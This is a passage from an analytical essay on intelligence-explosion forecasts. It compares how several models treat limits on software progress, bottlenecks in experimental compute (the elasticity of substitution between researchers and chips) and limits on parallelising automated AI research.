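x / (1 + |x|)

At the median values, x starts at −0.05, and the correction changes it to about −0.048. The correction is larger when returns are high. It also makes a slowdown gentler, because the company can return to longer training runs when progress slows.

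Including retraining hardly changes the overall results. With retraining, 57% of runs make at least three years of progress in one year and 19% make at least ten, compared with 56% and 17% in the comparison runs without it. These differences may be random, since the paper's main simulation, which also leaves out retraining, gives 57% and 18%.

The retraining variant sets no minimum length for a training run. This is a small problem in the median simulation, where the pace of progress never rises more than a third above its initial level, so training only has to become about a quarter shorter, but it is a serious problem in the fastest simulations. With returns at 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, software at its fastest doubles in about an hour, even with the correction for retraining, while a large training run today takes about three months. Some AI research may not require training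 a new model from scratch, but progress this fast would be possible only if nearly all of it avoided that delay. A minimum training time would therefore lower the estimated chances of the most extreme outcomes more than the retraining variant does.

### Is the model more precise than its evidence?

One reader objected that the paper's model was too elaborate for the evidence behind it. For example, the critic saw nothing in the paper to rule out a gain from better learning algorithms of 300 times, or even three million times, instead of the guessed 3 to 30. The critic expected many people to read the headline percentages without reading how the inputs were chosen, and to assume there was much more evidence behind them.

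Davidson replied that the model is very simple, about four lines of code, and that most of the paper's length goes into estimating the inputs. Writing down the calculation lets other people substitute their own values, which would be harder with an informal guess. He agreed that the ceiling is much more uncertain than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would assign more probability to very dramatic explosions. But he disagreed that the paper has no evidence about the ceiling. He pointed to the estimated gap between AI training and human learning, and said that ten orders of magnitude is a very large improvement by the standards of most technologies.

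Davidson and Houlden warn that the model is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers", but their simulation still turns a range of guesses into a percentage, which is the problem the critic identified. The effect of widening the range for the ceiling depends on returns. It would change the median run fairly little but have a considerable effect on the chance of ten or more years of progress in one year, because 40% of the runs currently have too low a ceiling to make that much progress at any speed.

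Like the ceiling, the initial speed-up rests largely on the judgement of a few researchers, but it has a larger effect on the median run. Better evidence about the speed-up might therefore improve the forecast of a moderately fast takeoff more than better evidence about the ceiling would.

### How do other models impose limits?

Epoch AI builds in a ceiling differently in its *direct approach interactive model*. Algorithmic efficiency grows at a baseline rate that falls towards zero as efficiency approaches a maximum multiple of its 2023 level. The default range for that maximum comes from an internal poll, so this ceiling is also a matter of judgement.

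Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole economy, with investment paying for chips, research and the automation of work. It uses Jones-type equations for both software and hardware, and multiplies each growth rate by a brake. For software level S, the equation is

growth rate of S = g × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

Here g is the growth rate without a limit, S₀ is the starting level and S_max is the ceiling. The fraction is the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, the limit cuts the growth rate by 10% after one order of magnitude of progress and by 50% after five. Epoch AI justifies the limit by pointing out that, as problems get larger, the running time of many standard algorithms already grows as slowly as theory allows.

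This brake in GATE slows growth much earlier than a logistic curve, which halves the growth rate only when software reaches half of its maximum. If software starts ten orders of magnitude below its maximum, GATE halves the growth rate by the time software reaches a hundred-thousandth of that maximum.

It is still gentler than the decline in returns that Davidson and Houlden use. The comparison below applies GATE's brake to their median run, with the same ceiling of 88 doublings. These figures also come from arithmetic, not from running either model's software.

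| Result | Returns fall steadily | GATE's brake on growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months for 20 doublings | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Months for 30 doublings | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| Months for 40 doublings | 15 | 10.2 |
| Highest pace, relative to the start | 1.33 times | 2.5 times |
| Doublings completed at the highest pace | 15 | 59 |
| Years of AI progress in the first year | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The two versions take almost the same time over the first 20 doublings, so an observer couldn't tell which was right from that time alone. They diverge afterward because the brake reduces the current growth rate but leaves the feedback loop at full strength, while lower returns weaken the loop itself. Once returns are below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before by a growing factor, and these factors multiply.

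GATE also limits total computing power, because computers produce heat. Its cap is 2 × 10^38 operations a year, the number that current types of chips could perform at their highest theoretical efficiency using 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. As the stock of computers grows, usable computing power approaches this cap but never exceeds it. Limits on both hardware and software therefore stop effective compute from growing forever in GATE. The full model also differs from Davidson and Houlden's in using dollars of investment, rather than AI labour, as its research input.

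The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how long AI would take to pass a series of milestones. In the first stage, AI takes over the coding at a leading AI project. In the second, it matches the best human researcher's taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself until it levels off at the limits of intelligence.

The AI Futures Project reports that the limits slow progress in the model somewhat but usually don't much change when superintelligence arrives. This is probably because of how superintelligence is defined in the model. An AI counts as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks. If the limits of intelligence are far above that level, they matter mostly after the forecast has ended.

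Acceleration is also less common in this model, even before it applies a limit. The AI Futures Project tested a case where better research taste is the only source of further progress after full automation. With the median parameters, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. The test leaves out the limits of intelligence and growth in computing power. The full model includes both, so an AI project can still reach superintelligence without a self-sustaining explosion.

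The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural measure than Davidson and Houlden's unit, the number of parallel workers. Using taste avoids converting every gain in capability into an equivalent number of extra copies, but it requires an estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The project bases that estimate on how fast AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures. Neither approach measures what happens to returns far above the human level.

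METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests how soon a distant ceiling could matter. The model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, AI efficiency rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035.

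Much of that growth would happen before full automation, whereas Davidson and Houlden count their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from full automation. If the two measures of efficiency are roughly comparable, most of METR's simulations would still be well short of even a fairly low ceiling in 2035, so a logistic limit would hardly affect them. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away would turn acceleration into slowdown after about two orders of magnitude of growth.

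## Do returns stay constant when computing power stops growing?

A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the feedback loop even while software is far below the ceilings on its quality discussed in the previous section. The constant-parameter model leaves this out because its labour weight, α, stays the same whether a laboratory's chips run a thousand AI researchers or a billion.

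If chips are plentiful, an additional researcher can test ideas straight away. But if a billion researchers already share the chips, most new ideas have to wait, and another researcher adds very little. In that case α falls as labour grows.

### The elasticity of substitution

How fast α falls depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. Inputs are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

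The usual formula is the one Kording and Marinescu apply to the whole economy, here with labour (L) and compute (C) measured relative to their starting levels:

R = [α₀ · L^ρ + (1−α₀) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The starting labour weight is α₀. From then on, the weight follows

α/(1−α) = α₀/(1−α₀) × (L/C)^ρ

When σ is 1, ρ is zero and α never changes. This is the Cobb-Douglas case from the earlier worked example. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and α falls as labour grows relative to compute.

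If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. The other values are those of the worked example: α₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. A tenfold rise in labour with compute fixed cuts α/(1−α) from 1 to 0.1, and α from 0.5 to about 0.09. Labour-only returns, αλ/β, fall from 1.2 to about 0.22. Research effort rises only 1.8-fold, and it would stay below double its starting level however much labour was added.

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. In every row, progress starts at the same pace as in the worked example, and better software adds labour but doesn't reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

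| Elasticity (σ) | α after a tenfold rise in labour | Labour-only returns then | Rise in labour that ends acceleration | Months until software is a thousand times better | Months until it is a million times better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.4-fold | 7.0 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 2.2-fold | 5.1 | 27 |
| 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 5.4-fold | 4.1 | 14 |
| 0.91 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 29-fold | 3.6 | 8.8 |
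| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | None | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 2.58 | 0.80 | 1.93 | None | 2.1 | 2.4 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, acceleration ends before software has doubled once. Progress continues because the chips still run experiments. But ideas keep getting harder to find, and extra labour can no longer make up for it. Software eventually grows as the fourth power of time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general conditions for endless acceleration. If σ is above 1, λ only has to exceed β, because labour can eventually do nearly all the work. If σ is exactly 1, αλ has to exceed β. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning every discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier. A fixed team of human researchers could then also set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

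These conditions describe what happens in the limit. With an elasticity of 0.91, software never becomes infinite, but a thousandfold improvement takes only about 12% longer than in the Cobb-Douglas case. An elasticity slightly below 1 has little effect on the first few months of a takeoff but a large effect later.

### The sceptical case

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that a shortage of compute would probably stop a software intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett would consider an explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they think this assumption is most likely wrong because research also needs data from experiments.

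Erdil and Barnett's evidence is indirect. Of the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest progress and the fastest growth in experimental compute, each about three- to fourfold a year. They think this suggests that experiments matter, although it doesn't show how well labour could replace them. For the elasticity of substitution, they use Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They say this is low enough for an explosion to die down within one order of magnitude of improvement.

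They don't show how they get that figure, but it could come from the table. With an elasticity of 0.7, acceleration ends once labour has grown 2.2-fold, well within an order of magnitude. In the same row, though, software improves a thousandfold in about five months. On this reading, "fizzling out" would mean that doublings start to take longer, and several more orders of magnitude of rapid progress could still follow.

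Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without a dramatic speed-up. This is mostly evidence about how research tasks depend on one another, which is a separate matter from the need for compute. They admit that all this evidence is of low quality and that AI research could have an elasticity of 1 or more, but they conclude that a software explosion is unlikely by default.

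A factory may be a poor guide to a research laboratory. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves.

### Two estimates from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations of one company in one year. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute for its needs. The mix should then respond to prices as follows:

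log(compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The ratio of wages to the price of compute rose sharply over the period, and compute per employee rose even faster. The slope of the fitted line is the estimated elasticity, 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments about as large as the company's biggest training runs. Whitfill and Wu define it as

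E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, x is 1,000. This version adds the amount of training compute to the regression, and the estimate drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments grows as well.

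The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. One version uses the price per operation, which was falling. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are substituting it for other inputs, in this case labor. The other version uses the price of the compute for a frontier experiment, which was rising because the largest models grew faster than the price per operation fell. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises can't easily do without it.

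Each version has a weakness. If the first were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. The second depends on a number Whitfill and Wu didn't have. They found one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of frontier experiments per company is constant in their main data by assumption. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much.

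They also varied the sample and the method.

| Variation | Elasticity using compute | Elasticity using frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

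The last row is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar throughout. Its elasticity of 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, whereas 2.58 is above it, and with a standard error of 0.10 it might equally be 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so complements can't be ruled out there either. The frontier-experiment estimates are more consistent, although they all come from regressions that treat every employee as equally skilled.

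A near-zero elasticity also fits poorly with the history of software. If the number of frontier experiments had been constant, and extra researchers had added nothing without more experiments, progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. The published growth rates show no such slowdown. Either companies ran more frontier experiments than assumed, or researchers learned a lot from smaller ones.

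### What OpenAI's budget implies

Ho and Whitfill use laboratory data in a different way. They leave the elasticity at 1 and estimate the current weights of labour and compute from what OpenAI spends on each. When effort depends on both inputs and software grows steadily, research returns are

r = growth of software ÷ [(1−α) × growth of compute + α × growth of staff]

For the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they use continuously compounded annual growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software. At these rates, compute grows 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software threefold.

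The weights come from the budget. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes compute 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, and including shares given to employees and a broader range of research spending, raises its share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the middle of that range, about two-thirds, which leaves a labour weight of one-third. The calculation is then

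r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Labour-only returns are a third of that, about 0.32. Using 59% for compute's share gives 0.40, and using 75% gives 0.23. All three are far below the 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's forecast.

Much of the gap comes from the adjustment for fixed computing power. Davidson and Houlden multiply by 0.75, while Ho and Whitfill multiply by a third. If Davidson and Houlden multiplied by a third and changed nothing else, their final figure would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

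The estimates also depend on how software progress is measured. Ho and Whitfill count only savings in training compute. Using Davidson and Houlden's broader measure, by which software improves 16-fold a year, raises r to 2.4 and labour-only returns to 0.8. If compute were also 59% of the budget, labour-only returns would be almost exactly 1.

Spending shares equal research weights only if laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. A company that can't hire good researchers fast enough will spend less on them than their contribution justifies, and its budget will understate α. Two problems with the earlier estimates apply here too: OpenAI's figures leave out research done elsewhere, and software growth may not have caught up with the jump in research spending after 2022.

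The calculation is cautious in one respect, since it holds α constant at one-third. If labour and experiments are complements, labour-only returns start at 0.32 and then fall. Tadepalli's estimates don't settle the matter, because the model behind them omits experimental compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be a strong complement to labour.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* raises a familiar problem that affects every existing estimate of r, which is that software and hardware improved together. Dividing up the growth rates more carefully cannot remove this problem.

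### Which replies address the falling weight?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, is the fullest reply to the sceptics. It accepts that compute could be a bottleneck but argues that elasticities from other industries exaggerate the problem. Some of its arguments support the claim that research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware, but others support only a fast start.

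In the formula for α, the weight falls because labour grows while the supply of useful experiments doesn't. Anyone replying to this argument therefore has to show that the supply keeps growing as software improves, or that research can proceed without it.

Davidson argues that the real input is the number of experiments, not compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If experiments and labour both grow in proportion to software, their ratio stays constant, so the weight α no longer falls. Acceleration then requires only that λ exceed β, whatever the elasticity. In the worked example, the relevant returns would be 2.4, twice the labour-only figure.

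The compute needed per experiment doesn't have to fall that quickly. Suppose the number of experiments grows as A^s, where A is the software level and s is less than 1. If labour and experiments are complements, research effort eventually grows at the slower rate of experiments, and returns approach sλ/β instead of zero. With the example's values, acceleration continues as long as s is above about 0.42.

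A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier, and their number doesn't grow this way. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm makes research runs and the main training run more productive by the same factor, so the number of frontier experiments that fit on the chips stays the same. A company could stop making its best model more capable and use the saved computing power for more experiments, but it would then be studying a system of fixed capability.

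Davidson replies that this argument would also have predicted a slowdown that didn't happen. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't strictly require near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because researchers could still run more and larger experiments below the frontier each year.

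**Smaller experiments.** Researchers may be able to learn about large models from small ones. In Forethought's earlier report, Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Using less compute per experiment multiplies the number of useful experiments, which is what x stands for in Whitfill and Wu's formula. They point out that a fixed x, however large, does not affect whether growth can accelerate forever.

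A fixed x can still postpone the bottleneck for a long time. With an elasticity of 0.5, acceleration normally ends when labour has grown 1.4-fold. If researchers could suddenly run ten times as many useful experiments, acceleration would end when labour had grown 14-fold. With a thousandfold gain, it would end at 1,400-fold, which is more than ten doublings of software. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn the same things from smaller and smaller runs.

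Whether they could depends partly on whether the most important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Josephson calls this empirical question a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. GPT-4 is a favourable case, because OpenAI was predicting how a known method would behave at a larger scale. Finding a new method is harder if its advantage barely shows in small runs. Researchers who could run only small experiments would have underestimated the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

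Abundant AI labour could check code for bugs before using any chips, pick the most promising experiments, stop each run as soon as the result is clear and analyse every result in depth. These savings are likely to be large at first, but each has a limit. Once nobody runs a faulty or unnecessary experiment, more checking gains nothing. Choosing experiments better therefore raises the starting pace and postpones the bottleneck, but it doesn't stop α from falling unless the choices keep improving as the AI does.

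Estimates from manufacturing concern the number of workers, but in AI research the workers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. With the manufacturing elasticity of about 0.7, even an unlimited supply of labour could speed up progress only five- or sixfold. If the guess is right and applies to fixed compute, that elasticity is too low for AI.

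Extra speed mostly raises the starting pace. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast counts as more labour in the formula, which brings the bottleneck closer. Greater intelligence can do more, because a cleverer researcher may learn more from each experiment. It addresses the falling weight to the extent that AI keeps learning more from each experiment as it improves, but the survey covers only the range between ordinary and excellent human researchers.

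**Reorganising research.** Elasticities tend to be higher over long periods than short ones. Davidson, following Jones, explains that a sudden influx of workers must at first use the existing equipment, but over the years firms invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. If AI researchers did this for their own field, the elasticity could approach 1 and α would stop falling. Davidson suggests that they might need only days or weeks. This timing is speculative, since new research methods may themselves need testing on the scarce chips.

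Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which, with unlimited labour, AI researchers could work out in their heads what a neural network would do and so run an experiment without a computer. This shows that labour and computing power aren't perfect complements in principle. But it doesn't help when hardware is fixed, because AI labour also runs on chips, and simulating a network by thinking about it would take far more computation than running it.

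**Other routes to better AI.** Progress might shift towards scaffolding, prompting and some kinds of fine-tuning, which need little compute. Eth and Davidson also consider a move from machine learning to systems that AI researchers design explicitly. Any one of these routes would fully address the falling weight if it led far enough. A route that needs no experiments but runs out after one order of magnitude would only speed up the start of the process.

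Davidson's remaining two points are that elasticities are hard to estimate and that the estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by orders of magnitude. Both points are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't show that the true elasticity is higher. Labour and experiments could just as well become harder to substitute for each other when their ratio is extreme.

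### Fast progress without acceleration

To choose an elasticity, Davidson asks how fast software could improve today if a laboratory had unlimited superintelligent labour but no extra chips. He applies the formula for research effort directly to the pace of progress, with α₀ at 0.5, and gets a maximum of twice today's pace when ρ is −1, 32 times when it is −0.2 and about a thousand times when it is −0.1. The economic estimates of ρ he has heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, he considers a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

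Davidson's conversion of maximum speeds into elasticities leaves out duplication of research effort. If the pace of research depends on effort to the power λ, and λ is 0.6, the value Davidson later used, then a ρ of −0.2 allows a maximum speed of only 8, which he would rule out as too low. A maximum of 30 would require a ρ above about −0.12. With this λ, his intuitions about speed therefore support an elasticity closer to 1 than he proposes.

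Davidson infers that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar speeds until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But with a thousand times today's labour, progress is about 10 times as fast as today if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. More importantly, whether progress accelerates depends on α, which falls much sooner than the speed levels off. With the same thousandfold increase in labour, α is 0.2 if ρ is −0.2 and 0.5 if ρ is 0. Using λ and β from the worked example, labour-only returns are then 0.48 and 1.2 respectively.

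It therefore matters whether α is 0.5 on the day of full automation, as the worked example assumes, or for today's human researchers. In the second case, α would already have fallen by the day of full automation, because Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation multiplies research labour by 900. Labour-only returns would then begin at 0.49 if ρ were −0.2, and at 0.81 if it were −0.1. They would begin above 1 only if ρ were above about −0.05, and three-quarters of Davidson's range lies below that. In that part of the range, AI research would still speed up greatly on the first day, but it would then decelerate unless experiments also needed less computing power.

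Davidson and Houlden's simulation, published four months after the note, keeps αλ fixed throughout each run and so leaves out this fall in α. In the note, Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least five orders of magnitude of growth in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. This definition sets a minimum speed but doesn't require acceleration, so a large enough jump on the day of full automation could meet it even if each later doubling took longer than the one before.

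## Can research always be sped up by adding more researchers?

Davidson and Houlden's forecast multiplies research labour by 900 on the day of full automation. It also assumes that λ, the duplication parameter, stays the same after the jump. That assumption would matter even if computing power for experiments were plentiful.

If λ is constant and above zero, the Jones equation implies that adding enough researchers can speed up research by any factor, though duplication raises the number needed. Making research s times as fast requires s^(1/λ) times as many researchers. If λ is 0.6, a thousandfold speed-up takes 100,000 times as many researchers, who would finish a year's work in under nine hours. Finishing it in a minute would take about 3.4 billion times the original number.

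The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls it implausible that adding researchers can always speed up research. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

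### From a few percent a year to a hundredfold

The assumption that adding researchers always speeds up research did little harm while the research workforce grew slowly. A workforce that grows by 4% a year takes about 173 years to become 900 times as large, which leaves plenty of time to develop better ways of dividing the work. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks such methods have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important constraint.

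Automation could expand the workforce much faster. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. If a day of expert research takes 500,000 tokens, those chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers (with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million), while frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as current models.

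According to the paper's supplement, some problems have to be solved in sequence, which limits how much adding researchers can help. The supplement also includes the caveat that economists have tested these growth models only against growth of a few percent a year.

Amdahl's law is the standard formula in computer science for how much parallel work can speed up a job. If a fraction f of the job is sequential and n processors share the rest equally, the job runs 1/(f + (1−f)/n) times as fast. The speed-up stays below 1/f however large n becomes, which is why *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes sequential work as a hard upper bound on the gains from parallelism. The table compares this formula with a constant λ.

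| Researchers, relative to today | Speed-up if λ is always 0.6 | Speed-up if 5% of the work is sequential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 100 | 16 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 251 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,981 | 20 |

The two formulas give almost the same result for a workforce a hundred times today's size, so we couldn't distinguish between them by measuring only at that size. For a workforce a million times today's size, their results differ by a factor of 200.

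Amdahl's law describes a job of fixed size, but research isn't quite like that. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses it alongside Gustafson's law, which applies when extra processors take on a larger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. A larger workforce could likewise investigate many more ideas in the same month. This helps if the ideas are independent, but not if the next useful idea depends on the results of the current experiment. The same passage cites Brooks's law, under which the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million.

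Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that some calculations in training runs and experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is coordination, since a million AI researchers need a million useful things to do and have to learn from one another's results.

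Research can't be sped up by trying every possibility at once, because there are too many. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters, each storing only one bit, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

### A limit on useful parallel work

Trammell proposes another input to research, which he calls parallelisation technology. It includes whatever helps a laboratory divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more computing power. The scarcer of the two, raw input or parallelisation technology, then limits effective research input.

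He describes the limit in words. A simple way to add it to the Jones equation is

dA/dt = δ · min(R, M)^λ · A^(1−β), where M = M₀ · A^μ

R is raw research input, M is the most input that current technology can use at once, and min(R, M) is the smaller of the two. Adding researchers therefore helps only when R is below M, while better coordination helps only when R is above M, which makes the two inputs perfect complements.

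M₀ is the initial limit, and the new parameter μ is the percentage by which the limit rises when software improves by 1%. Tying the limit to the general software level is a simplification, because a laboratory could also work on coordination directly. But Trammell notes that raising the limit is a research problem, subject to the same constraints as any other.

Suppose AI does all the research and labour is the only input, so that R grows in proportion to A. Once the limit binds, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(μλ−β). Growth accelerates if μ is above β/λ. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which look like this in the equation when λ is greater than β:

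| How fast the limit rises | Condition | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least as fast as research input | μ is 1 or more | The usual model's explosion still happens |
| More slowly than research input, but faster than the technological frontier | μ is between β/λ and 1 | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | μ equals β/λ | Automation can raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating |

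The table measures the "frontier" in the second case by the research effort needed for steady growth, which rises as A^(β/λ). The equation also allows a fourth outcome, in which μ is below β/λ and each doubling takes longer than the last.

Historical estimates of r remain useful in this model. If r is below 1, software progress on fixed hardware won't explode, with or without the limit. If r is above 1, the usual model predicts an explosion, but in this model, whether one occurs also depends on μ.

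The limit also changes what an estimate of λ means. With the example value of 0.6, a 1% increase in researchers raises the pace of research by 0.6% below the limit and has no effect above it. For a related reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Trammell, 2026) does not assume that λ and β are constant. It defines acceleration by how strongly research responds at a given moment, and warns that a response strong enough for acceleration today may not last.

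### A hundred times as many researchers

Suppose a laboratory suddenly has a hundred times as many researchers. With λ fixed at 0.6, research becomes about 16 times as fast (100^0.6). But if the laboratory only has enough tools for ten times its original workforce, nine out of ten researchers add nothing, and research becomes about 4 times as fast (10^0.6).

What happens next depends on μ. The table shows the results for this laboratory, assuming that software doubled every three months before the jump, that β is 0.25, and that every doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers. The tenfold limit and the values of μ are made up.

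| Limit on parallel work | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until software is a thousand times better | Months until it is a million times better | Months until infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| μ = 1 | 0.78 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| μ = 0.7 | 0.89 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| μ = 0.42 (β/λ) | 1 | 7.5 | 15 | Never |
| μ = 0.2 | 1.09 | 12 | 40 | Never |

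These times are very short because the example leaves out scarce computing power and the time it takes to train models, so the differences between the rows matter more than the times themselves. When μ is 1, the explosion takes four times as long as it would without a limit, but it has the same shape. When μ is 0.7, it takes nearly eight times as long. When μ is 0.42 or below, there is no explosion, although software still improves a thousandfold within a year even when μ is 0.2.

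A low initial limit therefore only delays an explosion, while a limit that rises too slowly prevents one. One hopeful argument is that AI researchers will be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell agrees that this could produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. In the example, a tenfold jump would raise M₀ and make every bounded row about four times as fast. It wouldn't cause an explosion in the "never" cases, because μ would stay the same.

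The limit holds research back less if computing power is also an input. With the labour weight of 0.5 from the earlier worked example, research input grows only as the square root of software, so a μ of 0.5 is enough for the limit to keep up. The threshold for acceleration is still 0.42, so the limit would slow an explosion without preventing it only in the narrow range of μ between 0.42 and 0.5.

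Even the favourable cases assume that the limit, M, can rise forever. If some steps have a shortest possible duration, M must eventually stop rising, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from generation times, since singular growth requires the time taken by each round of improvement to shrink towards zero.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence isn't enough to establish whether or when one would happen. That seems right, because the outcome depends on a parameter that, as he says, researchers have barely studied.

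### How could researchers measure the limit?

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. The results would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Keeping the period short and the starting point identical would help separate this effect from ideas getting harder to find as discoveries accumulate.

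Researchers could estimate the current limit from a single round of tests, but to estimate μ they would have to repeat the tests with better models and coordination tools. If a tenfold improvement in software raised the useful number of agents from 1,000 to 3,000, μ would be about 0.48, just above the threshold in the example. If the number rose to 2,000 instead, μ would be about 0.30, well below the threshold.

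A field's history also offers evidence about whether more researchers would have sped it up. If ten improvements to a training program work equally well in any order, ten teams could have found them at the same time, but if each works only because of the one before, extra teams would have had to wait. Small problems may still be a poor guide to frontier research, where experiments take much longer and success is harder to define.

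In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that existing evidence already suggests diminishing returns from large groups. He reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured research labour and experiments measured progress, λ would be about 0.1. Both are poor measures, though, because agents may use extra tokens to think for longer about each experiment, and the number of experiments also depends on the available chips.

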